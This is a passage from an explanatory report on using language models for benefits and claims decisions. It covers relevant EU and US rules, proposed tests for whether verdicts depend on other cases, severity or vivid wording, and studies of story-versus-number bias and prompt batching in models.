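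The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states then began to revise the proposal, and their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They were still negotiating in May, when the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) went to a further meeting. The existing wording applies unless an amendment takes effect.

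California regulates the substance of some decisions more directly. *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. The software must base its determination, as applicable, on the patient's medical history, the individual clinical circumstances presented by the provider, and other relevant information in the record. It may not rely solely on a group dataset. It also may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. A refusal sent to a physician must include the name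 and direct telephone number of the professional who made the decision.

Similar rules apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. The federal regulation (eCFR, July 2026) requires plans to consider each person's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes, along with the coverage criteria. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from the agency that runs Medicare, explains that an algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own record. A plan may use software to predict how long someone will need care after a hospital stay, but it can't end the care based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no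 longer meets the requirements for that level of care.

CMS (2025) decided not to finalise a separate proposal for "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence" in these plans. The general duty to consider the person's own record remained, but further changes are possible. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes a major overhaul of the programme that CMS proposed on November 20, 2026.

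None of these rules would govern the woman's Medicaid renewal. The GDPR is European law, and the two American rules concern whether a treatment is necessary, not whether someone still qualifies for Medicaid. She would have to rely on more general protections, such as the right to a hearing, which owes much to the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). But a hearing mostly helps people who know something has gone wrong and ask for one.

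The American rules come close to requiring moral attention because they list facts that must go into the decision, but they don't expressly address what else the prompt may contain. An insurer could give the model the doctor's notes together with 24 other patients' records and reasonably argue that it had complied, even though the decision might depend on the other records.

### Three requirements a tester can measure

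An agency needs a more precise standard than "individual circumstances". The arguments above support three requirements, and a tester can check each by changing one thing and comparing the verdicts.

| Requirement | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separability: verdicts do not depend on other cases | The other files in the prompt, the file's position, or the verdicts before it | The verdict stays the same |
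| Responsiveness: verdicts depend on the facts that matter, above all severity | One relevant fact, such as how often the attacks occur | The verdict or score moves in the right direction |
| Neutrality: verdicts do not depend on volume, or on vividness that adds no information | The number of people said to be waiting, or the style of the doctor's letter | The verdict stays the same |

The usual measure of separability is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes between two conditions when the difference should not matter. Some decisions may change even when the prompt is identical, because of randomness in the computation. The tester should therefore run the same prompt twice, count the decisions that change, and see how many more change when the other files are different.

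Some decisions can't be fully separable. If a foundation can afford only 100 grants, each applicant's result has to depend on the other applications. But the foundation can still keep the scores separable by scoring each application on its own and comparing applications only when it sets the cut-off.

To test responsiveness, someone could write versions of the woman's file in which the attacks come once a year, once a month, once a week, and two or three mornings a week. The model's probability of granting an exemption should never fall as the attacks become more frequent, and at some point the verdict should change. Someone who knows the state's rule should set that point before seeing the model's answers. Severity needs particular care because categories tend to hide it. For example, the same diagnosis code could cover a person who has one attack a year and a person who has 130.

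Neutrality is the hardest to test fairly, because vivid writing often contains information. "She wakes unable to move her legs" is both more vivid and more specific than "she has episodic weakness". A fair comparison keeps the frequency, length and consequences of the attacks the same and changes only the style. The number of cases can also be informative. Ten thousand identical posts within an hour suggest a spam campaign, and a moderator would be right to take that into account. But the number of other Medicaid renewals due this month is not evidence about the woman's condition.

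A system that refuses everyone has a flip rate of zero. It is perfectly separable, and it is neutral because no story or number can change its answer. It fails only the test of responsiveness, since someone with 130 attacks a year gets the same answer as someone with one. A system that exempts everyone would get the same results on all three tests.

A low flip rate can also make less extreme systems look better than they are. Suppose a model approves 3% of files, chosen entirely at random. Two runs would disagree on only about 6% of files (2 × 0.03 × 0.97), yet almost every file approved in the first run would be refused in the second. An agency should therefore report the approval rate with the flip rate, and check separately how many approved files are approved again in a second run.

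Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If an operator tells the model to disregard emotional language so that it will be more neutral, the model might give too little weight to the medical facts in an emotional letter. A tester who measured only neutrality would see the score improve and miss that the model had become less responsive.

### Equal weight and unequal effort

Giving cases equal weight can mean spending much more time on some than on others, because easy files need little. Suppose an office has 1,000 files and 100 hours of staff time, which is six minutes per file if split equally. If payroll data are enough to decide 900 of the files, and a person can confirm each one in a minute, those files take 15 hours. That leaves 85 hours for the other 100, or 51 minutes each, which is enough to read a doctor's letter and make a call.

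People with easy files lose nothing if the short check reaches the right answer. But classing a file as easy is also a decision about the person, and it has to depend on the facts that matter. If the office sorts files only by hours worked and diagnosis codes, the woman's file will look like an easy refusal, so she will get one minute and the time saved will go to other people.

### When a million people count as a thousand

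Officials also make decisions about everyone at once, such as whether to use the lenient or the strict setting, or how many reviewers to hire. Psychic numbing could matter here even if the system handles each file well. The earlier psychophysical formula describes it, here with the constant set to 1 and the exponent called a:

v(N) = Nᵃ

If a is 0.5, a million people count as 1,000, the square root of their number. Each person counts for 0.001 on average, and one more person would add about 0.0005.

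When a is 0.5, the total also depends on how people are grouped. If ten states each consider 100,000 of them, each state's group counts as about 316, and the ten groups together count as about 3,160. That is about three times as much as the same people would count in a single group. The total is the same under every grouping only if a is 1, which is a good reason for a public agency to treat 1 as the standard.

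This can affect the choice of setting. In the Medicaid example, the strict setting wrongly refuses 15,000 people and the lenient one refuses 5,000. To a decision-maker whose a is 0.5, those groups count as about 122 and 71, so three times as many refusals seem only 73% worse. If the decision-maker also counts in full the money saved by preventing wrongful exemptions, the strict setting will look better than it should.

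Undervaluing a total is different from neglecting a single file. When a model decides only whether the woman is exempt, N is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The curve therefore predicts no loss of weight for her, however many people are in the programme. If the model ignores her doctor's page, something else must be the cause. A system may also read every page carefully and still apply a threshold chosen by someone who saw little difference between 5,000 refusals and 15,000.

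A tester can estimate *a* by asking a model to choose between programmes that help different numbers of people, and can detect neglect by changing a fact in one person's file. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the other. A model might also apply the discount on totals to individuals, which the neutrality test would reveal.

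## Testing whether a model weighs people by story or by number

A tester can run the classic donation experiments on a language model in an afternoon. In March and April 2026, Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers from 16 models in ten experiments. His study is the most direct evidence so far on whether models favour people with stories, though several of its main findings look different when measured in dollars.

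### How the donation test works

In the basic experiment, the prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give some of it to Save the Children. The model had to choose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. Some prompts described a hungry child such as Rokia, in words adapted from Small and colleagues. Others gave figures on hunger in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Raiyan used five different children and several wordings of each text, so that the result would not depend on one name or phrase.

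He also ran each prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, a model almost always picks the most likely token, so Raiyan used three runs per condition. At 0.7, the answers vary more, and he used ten.

These prompts cast the model as a donor rather than an official. In nine of the ten experiments, they also told the model to answer "as a person would" in an economics study. Only the basic experiment included prompts without this instruction. A model that gives less to a large group under this instruction may just be imitating a human participant well. It might behave differently if told to decide claims.

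### The gap in dollars

In the basic experiment, models gave an average of $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 when shown statistics instead, a gap of 27 cents (pooled d = 0.22). People in the original Rokia experiment gave $1.66 more to the child, but that result failed to replicate.

Even 27 cents may be too high. When Raiyan splits the 3,726 answers by temperature, the gap is 30 cents at temperature 0 and 12 cents at 0.7. Most of the answers come from the higher temperature, so the average gap is about 17 cents.

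The models also differed widely, as these examples show:

| Model | Named child | Figures | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-trained | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
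| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

The results at both extremes are shaky. Kimi K2.5's score rests on only 35 answers. GPT-5.2 gave the named child 40 cents more at temperature 0 but a dollar less at 0.7, while GPT-OSS-120B gave the child 40 cents less at 0 and $2.20 more at 0.7. An agency that tests a model at one temperature and runs it at another could be wrong even about which group the model favours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30 for a gap of five cents because its answers hardly varied. All of these models except the open ones from 2024 were recent when Raiyan tested them, but their developers have since released successors, so the scores are a poor guide to the models an agency would buy today.

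Llama 3 70B comes in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-trained version, which has been trained further to respond to requests. The effect size d was 0.47 for the base version and 1.38 for the instruction-trained one, and Raiyan takes this as evidence that such training amplifies the effect of a story. But the dollar gap rose only from 86 to 99 cents, and d increased mostly because the trained version's answers varied less. The true gap could be larger, since the trained version gave every named child the maximum and might have given more without the limit. The smaller Llama pair doesn't provide a usable comparison, because its base version often failed to answer in the required format and its trained version gave $5 every time. The one remaining comparison is weak evidence for changing how developers train models.

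The limit affected other models too. Five of the 16 averaged the full $5 for a named child, and two of those also gave $5 when shown the figures. The test can't detect a preference in a model that always gives the maximum. Without those two models, the pooled d rises slightly, to 0.27. A tester could avoid most of this problem by piloting the prompts and raising the budget until few answers reach the limit.

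As in the human experiment, the two texts differed in more than whether they told a story. Rokia's text included a promise that "her life will be changed for the better" by the gift, but the statistical text had no information about what a gift would achieve. A donor who cared only about results might therefore give more to Rokia.

Another of Raiyan's experiments shows how much the wording matters. When the models were asked to help with medical care in Appalachia, Moldova or Mali, the amounts they gave in response to a named child's story and to regional figures differed by more than a dollar, with a d of about 1.1. The stories described a child whose life was in danger without financial help, while the figures described poverty and untreated illness across a region. The models and the budget were the same as in the basic experiment, so a tester should not treat any single value of d as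 a model's fixed degree of bias. Among the named children, the American girl received $4.08 on average and the girl from Mali $3.80, although the prompt gave the girl from Mali the lower body weight.

A name alone did not increase giving. Raiyan started with a bare mention of someone in need and added details one at a time. Adding the age, seven, raised the average by 38 cents, perhaps because it showed how vulnerable the child was. Giving then fell to $3.27 as he added her sex, name and home town, and recovered to $3.62 only with a full story. If claims systems behave similarly, removing names from files would do little to make treatment more even. The tester should concentrate on the letters and free-text notes.

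### Whether larger numbers count for more

To test for psychic numbing, Raiyan varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. Average giving fell 28%, from $3.29 to $2.38. The number of children explained only about 6% of the variation in answers, and two models, Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B, did not respond to it.

The drop may have little to do with numbing. Divided among three million children, $5 is less than a five-thousandth of a cent each, and a donor might reasonably prefer a cause in which a small gift could make a visible difference. The texts also differed in more than the number, since the version with one child named Amara, aged six, and the version with 100,000 children named no one. A fair comparison would name one child in every version or in none.

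In a separate experiment, models gave $3.60 to one fully described child who needed medical treatment and $3.59 to a group of eight described in similar detail. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect". Without the descriptions, the single child received $3.33 and the group $3.13, so the descriptions raised the group's donation more. But equal giving is a mistake only if a dollar does more good for the group. If a dollar buys the same treatment in both cases, a donor who values every child equally has no reason to give the group more.

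Neither experiment can therefore estimate the exponent *a*, which describes how a decision-maker's valuation grows with the number of people. A better question for a benefits model is how much an agency should spend to prevent a given number of wrongful refusals, with no upper limit on the answer. If the model would spend S₁ for N₁ people and S₂ for N₂ people, then

a = log(S₂ / S₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

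Suppose the answers are $1 million for 100 people and $10 million for 10,000. The second group is 100 times larger, but the amount is only ten times larger, so *a* is 0.5. If *a* were 1, the second answer would be $100 million. The prompt should state that each refusal does the same harm and that the money is available, so that the model has no other reason to spend less per person on the larger group.

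The result will probably depend on whether the two numbers appear in the same prompt. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel. When nine instruction-trained models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents relating ratings to amounts ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Two of the models also rated all the amounts in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. At an exponent of 0.2, the rating for a £12 win is only 2.3 times the rating for a £0.20 win, although the amount is 60 times as large. At 0.95, the rating is about 49 times as high.

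These experiments concerned money, but a similar effect could matter when a model scores the severity of claims one at a time. The model might score 130 attacks a year only slightly higher than 12. Putting other claimants in the prompt might spread out the scores, but each person's score would then depend on who else was included. An agency could instead try including the same few invented examples in every prompt, with a suggested score for each, so that every file has the same points of comparison.

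Flat ratings don't always lead to poor choices. Marks and Vollberg had the models choose between a gamble and a sure amount, and five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average. A tester should therefore measure the decision the system will make, in the format it will use. Format alone can have a large effect. In *TPvG* (2026), models kept £6.03 more for themselves when they made moral decisions in a sequence than when they answered once.

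Sensitivity to numbers can also disappear when a model gets the information as an image. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on dilemmas in which an action would save some people and sacrifice others. The ratio of people saved to sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were in text, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 across that range. When the same dilemmas were shown as video-game-style pictures that included the text, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The models could read the text in the pictures almost perfectly, so poor reading does not explain the difference.

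The doctor's letter about the woman with periodic paralysis is also an image, a scanned page, though a letter is very different from a game scene. A tester could submit her file with the scan and then with an accurate transcript, varying the stated frequency of attacks in each. If the verdict changes with the frequency only in the transcript, the agency should transcribe letters before the model sees them.

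### What reduced the gap

Raiyan tried several ways of making models treat the named child and the larger group more equally. The clearest results came from changing the instructions on how to reason before answering:

| Reasoning instruction | Named child | Figures | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
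| Think about welfare per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Asking the model to reason step by step more than doubled the gap, even though the instruction also asked it to consider how many people could be helped and how to use the money most effectively. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes another more likely, but he did not analyse the written reasoning to check this. Instruction-trained Llama 3 70B reached a d of 6.37 with step-by-step reasoning, largely because it gave every named child exactly $5.

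Reasoning about welfare per dollar removed the gap by raising both gifts, by 40 cents in response to the figures and by 15 cents for the named child. Raiyan recommends that organisations put similar instructions in their prompts. That makes sense for a charity choosing between programmes, but a Medicaid claimant's entitlement does not depend on how much welfare each dollar buys, and a model with this instruction might count the cost of her care against her. A closer equivalent for a benefits office would be to have the model go through each legal criterion and cite the relevant evidence. Raiyan did not test that, and since his step-by-step instruction backfired, an agency should test its own wording before relying on it.

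An agency should not expect models to become neutral just because they can see both cases. Raiyan reports that side-by-side comparison halved the effect, from a d of 0.14 to 0.07. But the lower figure compares gifts to the child alone with gifts when both appeals appeared together, so it doesn't measure how the model divided its money between them. When models had to divide $5, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the general fund $1.28, and kept the rest. That gap of $1.19 is far larger than the 16-cent gap when models saw one appeal at a time. The two gaps aren't fully comparable, though, because a model dividing a budget can give to one cause only by taking from the other or from what it keeps.

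A short lesson on the identifiable victim effect made the effect stronger in models. Almost all of them (94.5%) could define it correctly when asked. After the lesson, they gave the same amount to the named child but 18 cents less in response to statistics, so the gap widened from 36 to 54 cents. In people, the same lesson had reduced gifts to Rokia. Raiyan's summary of the remedies makes the lesson look partly successful. It lists the lesson as lowering d from 0.35 to 0.19, but 0.19 is the size of the fall in gifts to the larger group.

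According to the summary, arithmetic problems also produced an 84% reduction. In that experiment, models first did either arithmetic or exercises about feelings, and those that did arithmetic gave the named child 51 cents less than those that did the feelings exercises. No group did neither, so the experiment can't show how much the arithmetic lowered giving and how much the feelings exercises raised it. Telling models to be "consistent and rational" made little difference: d was 0.27, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 under two other messages about the effect.

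### Emotion without new facts

Donation experiments mix emotion with information about need, but other researchers have tried to add emotion alone. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated short stories and pictures before moral questions. Some stories were pleasant, such as one about a picnic, and others were unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell. Unpleasant stories lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the right answer by an average of 30 percentage points in cases where that answer was clear.

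Adding any story at all caused much of that drop. Compared with a neutral story, such as one about getting ready for work, an unpleasant one lowered the probability of the right choice by at most nine points in any of the four models. But emotion had a much larger effect on Gemma 3 4B in a different task, which asked models to judge everyday behaviour. Its probability of calling an action wrong was 53 points higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Three of the four models were small, and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so newer and larger models may be less affected.

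Some evidence suggests that emotional wording affects larger models less. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a few words such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to descriptions of the same act. Qwen3-8B's ratings of how acceptable the act was moved by more than a point in each direction on a seven-point scale, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moved much less. With some models, the added emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no systematic shift.

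*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone might break a moral rule to help another person. Sauter and Schirmer added vivid suffering, spelled out the consequences of acting, or made the person in need a relative. Most of the models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. In a survey of 132 people, vivid suffering shifted answers by about 10 points and a family tie by about 12, so the models responded broadly as people did. Even so, neither vivid wording nor a family tie should affect a benefits office's decisions.

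Emotion may also change how a model judges a claimant's moral character. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated a person's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if that person was a victim. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the verdicts of four models were fairly stable when only surface details changed, but highly sensitive to the point of view. A benefits file might contain a claimant's letter in the first person or a caseworker's summary in the third, so a tester should compare the two while keeping the facts the same.

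For the woman with periodic paralysis, the tester could write four letters. Two would describe monthly attacks, one in plain language and one vividly, and the other two would describe attacks two or three mornings a week in the same two styles. If the more frequent attacks raise the model's probability of granting an exemption by 40 percentage points and vivid writing raises it by 4, style has a tenth of the effect of severity. If vivid writing raises it by 30, a claimant's chances depend almost as much on how vividly her doctor writes as on how ill she is. A further version should replace the vivid sentences with neutral ones of the same length, because Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that extra text can change a verdict even when it has little emotional content.

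### The only case, or case 412,006 of a million

None of these experiments directly tests whether one person's case gets less weight when a model is told it is deciding many. A direct test would give the model the same complete file twice, each time in a clean context. The two prompts would be identical except that one would say "This is the only case to be decided" and the other "This is case 412,006 of 1,000,000".

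As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Context Over Content*. They kept the text being judged the same and found that adding one sentence about the consequences often made the verdicts more lenient. One version of that sentence mentioned release to "millions of users", but all the versions concerned the future of the model that had written the text, not the number of cases the judge was deciding.

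In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) varied the workload in a simulated hospital run by GPT-4o-mini. When a reviewing agent could check only one decision per time step, the share of cases it reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. It still caught about the same share of the biased decisions it reviewed (85.7%, compared with 81.6% without the limit), so there was no sign that it judged those cases less carefully. Arslan does not report telling the reviewer how many cases were waiting, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the number would affect its judgments.

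The volume test needs some extra prompts. "The only case" might suggest that the case is unusually important, so the tester should also include a prompt with no sentence about volume. Another prompt could present 412006 as a file reference, to check whether the model reacts to any large number. Labels such as "case 3 of 10" and "case 300 of 1,000" would show whether any effect grows with the total. The files should include some clearly eligible cases, some clearly ineligible ones and many close ones, because giving a case slightly less weight is most likely to change the decision when the case is close.

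Suppose a tester runs 2,000 representative files with both main labels. With the million-case label, 80 files change from exemption to refusal and 40 change the other way. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often, and a split as uneven as 80 to 40 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The net change is 40 files, or 2%, which would mean 20,000 more refusals in a million cases. With only 200 files, the same rates would give a split of 8 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in ten.

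A loss of attention might not show up in approval rates, so the tester should also run each file with and without its most important evidence. Suppose that when the woman's case is the only one, the model exempts her in 70% of runs with her doctor's page and 20% without it, a difference of 50 points. If the million-case label lowers the first figure to 55% and leaves the second at 20%, the difference shrinks to 35 points. The model has then given less weight to the fact that sets her apart, even if the label makes no difference to most other files and the overall approval rate barely changes.

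Models learn from text in which people describe high-volume work as routine, so they might write shorter, less careful reasoning when a prompt resembles that text. They might just as plausibly treat the label as irrelevant, particularly if the instructions set out the legal test clearly. A working agent could also get the same information without a label, from a progress counter in a tool's output or from file numbers that increase by one each time. An operator who doesn't want to wait for the experiment can keep such counters out of the context, since the scheduling software can count the cases without showing the model the total.

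## Putting many cases into one prompt

Several researchers have tested how a model decides a case when the prompt includes other cases, as it does when an operator batches them to save money. Nobody seems to have tested how a model decides when the prompt only mentions that a million other cases are waiting.

### What batching saves

Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each case takes 400. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for instructions it has stored in a cached prefix, the costs per case are:

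| Arrangement | Instructions | Case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case per prompt | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 25 cases per prompt | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| One case per prompt, stored instructions | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 25 cases per prompt, stored instructions | 4 | 400 | 404 |

Batching at full price saves 960 tokens per case, while storing the instructions saves 900 and keeps each person's file in a separate prompt. In batches of fewer than ten, each case's share of the full-price instructions is more than 100 tokens, so separate prompts with stored instructions are cheaper.

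Batching is more appealing when the cases are very short. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a cost estimate for a platform that moderates a billion posts a month, each 100 characters long, or about 29 tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, reading the posts alone would cost about $28,600 a month. Putting 1,000 tokens of rules in front of every post would add $1 million, or $100,000 if the rules were cached. With 25 posts to a prompt, the rules would add $40,000 even without caching. Anthropic's own estimate assumes a prompt that handles posts in batches.

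"Batch" can also refer to a service Anthropic sells, in which customers submit many requests together at a lower price. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service processes each request independently, so a person's file in one request can't affect the verdict on someone else's in another.

### The case for batching

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets that trained research assistants had already coded, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets in each prompt. With 100 per prompt, six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the cost fell by about 84%. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. Several models became better at identifying a tweet's topic in large batches, possibly because the other tweets made the boundaries between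 categories clearer.

Medical researchers have had similar results. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, asked four models which of 790 publications belonged in a review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. Ninety-three did. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% of the 93 at every batch size below 790, and 98% when all 790 were in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 85% when it judged publications one at a time, but 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5 mini, however, dropped from 88% in batches of 200 to 48% in batches of 400.

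Some of the improvement may have come from information in the neighbouring publications. The prompt told the models to include a publication if it came from the same study as one they had already included, and a model that sees one publication at a time can't follow that rule. A benefits office has no equivalent reason to show a model other people's files.

Both teams shuffled their items once and kept that order, so neither could see whether an item's answer would change if it appeared alongside different items. This matters little for the social scientists Pipal and colleagues have in mind. A researcher who wants to know what share of tweets oppose a law can accept errors that cancel out, especially if they are smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6 to 21% in this dataset. Errors in a benefits office don't cancel out for the people affected, because someone who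 wrongly loses their cover isn't helped when someone else is wrongly exempted.

### The same case among different neighbours

Xie and Alanwar designed their study to detect changes in individual verdicts. They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In the first, models rated the harm in social media comments on a five-level scale, and the decision was whether a comment reached the level of personal insults or harassment. In the second, the models graded pupils' short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and the decision was whether the answer was correct. In the third, they guessed the star ratings of customer reviews, and the decision was whether the rating was at least four stars.

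Each model judged every item alone, then three more times in random batches of 25. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Xie and Alanwar also measured how many decisions changed after trivial edits to the prompt, such as relabeling the items or rewording the instruction. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed between two random divisions into batches and, for comparison, the largest effect of a trivial edit.

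| Model | Harm: new batch | Harm: trivial change | Grading: new batch | Grading: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
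| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 |

The first five models have 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other four have 14 to 32 billion. The larger models were generally steadier. A new batch changed 6 to 15% of their decisions, compared with 11 to 22% for the smaller models. But Qwen3-32B changed nearly as many harm decisions as Qwen3-8B, so size alone may not solve the problem. The grading prompt told the models to grade each answer on its own, but that didn't solve the problem either.

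In the second task, Qwen3-4B gave the answer about an organism's range of tolerance partial credit as item 14 of one batch and item 15 of another, but full credit as item 8 of a third. A teacher who saw only the partial grade would find nothing missing, because the pupil's answer almost exactly matched the reference answer.

Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. For the five smaller models, batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010. To see how so many decisions can change while accuracy stays about the same, let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of decisions that are wrong in two runs, and e₁₂ the share that are wrong in both. The share of decisions that differ between the runs is then

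F = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Suppose a model gets 25% of cases wrong in each of two runs, and 18% of cases are wrong in both. Accuracy is 75% both times, but 14% of the decisions change, with 7% going from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right.

Batching can also change how strict a system is. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it read them alone and 31% when it read them in batches. In a separate sample of comments aimed at a racial group, its rate fell from 58% alone to 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B's rose from 49% to 55%. A platform could therefore change how much abuse it removes, and whom it protects, by changing how it groups comments into prompts.

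### A better score and worse decisions

Batching can improve an overall score even while most of the decisions it changes get worse. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models select studies for five reviews of software engineering research, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6 to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3 to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

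In one review, 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant. Batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 of its decisions got worse and 29 improved. In the published counts, Llama newly selected 101 studies, of which 29 were relevant and 72 were not, and dropped 13 that it had selected before, all of them relevant. The score still rose because F2, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of relevant studies that a model finds with the share of its selections that are relevant, and gives much more weight to the first.

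That trade-off is reasonable for a reviewer, who can discard the 72 irrelevant studies later. If the studies were benefit claims, the 13 would be eligible people who lost their benefits when the office started batching, and reporting the higher score would not reveal those losses.

Whether batching made Llama select more or fewer studies also depended on how common relevant studies were. It selected more in the four reviews where fewer than 20% were relevant. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, the share it selected fell by 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards selecting a middling share of each batch, although a single balanced review can't establish this. Telling Llama the true proportion changed none of the 6,642 batched decisions. If benefits models behave similarly, a claimant's chances could depend on whether the office sorts likely refusals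 into the same batches.

A model may also miss cases altogether when a batch is very large. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) gave models 1,131 records from a search for research on the social meaning of gaze. The team later confirmed that 316 were eligible. GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of these when given the records in files of about 100 and 66.8% when given them all at once. For Gemini 3, the figures were 77.2% and 66.1%. One human reviewer and a team of four assistants each found about 82%.

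The comparison slightly favours the smaller files. The team checked the full text of a record only if a person or one of two small-file runs had selected it, so an eligible record found only by an all-at-once run would not count. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a second small-file run of GPT-5.4, which had no influence on what the team checked, did about as well as the first. But those two runs disagreed on 94 records despite using the same model, instructions and files, and 29 of those were eligible records that only one run had kept. An agency therefore needs to know how much its system's results vary from run to run before it attributes a change in results to batching.

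### Order, position and neighbours

A new random batch changes three things at once: which other items are in the prompt, what order they come in, and the position of the item itself. Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing some and keeping the others fixed. For Qwen3-8B on harmful comments, the average results were:

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the other comments | 9.3% |
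| Order of the whole batch, including the comment's own position | 12.8% |
| The other comments and their order, but not the comment's position | 13.0% |
| Everything | 14.9% |

Changing everything affects 14.9% of decisions. Keeping the same comments in the prompt but changing everything else affects 12.8%, so the choice of the other comments adds 2.1 points, or about a seventh of the total. By the same subtraction, the comment's own position adds 1.9 points. Most of the rest comes from the order of the other comments. Across the five smaller models and both ambiguous tasks, order accounted for 62 to 80% of the changed decisions, and the choice of the other comments for no more than 14%.

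It is hard to justify a different verdict because someone sorted the same 25 files by date instead of surname. A verdict that changes with the other files in the prompt is much easier to defend, because one could argue that a file looks stronger or weaker beside certain others, as a teacher might mark an essay after reading the rest of the class's.

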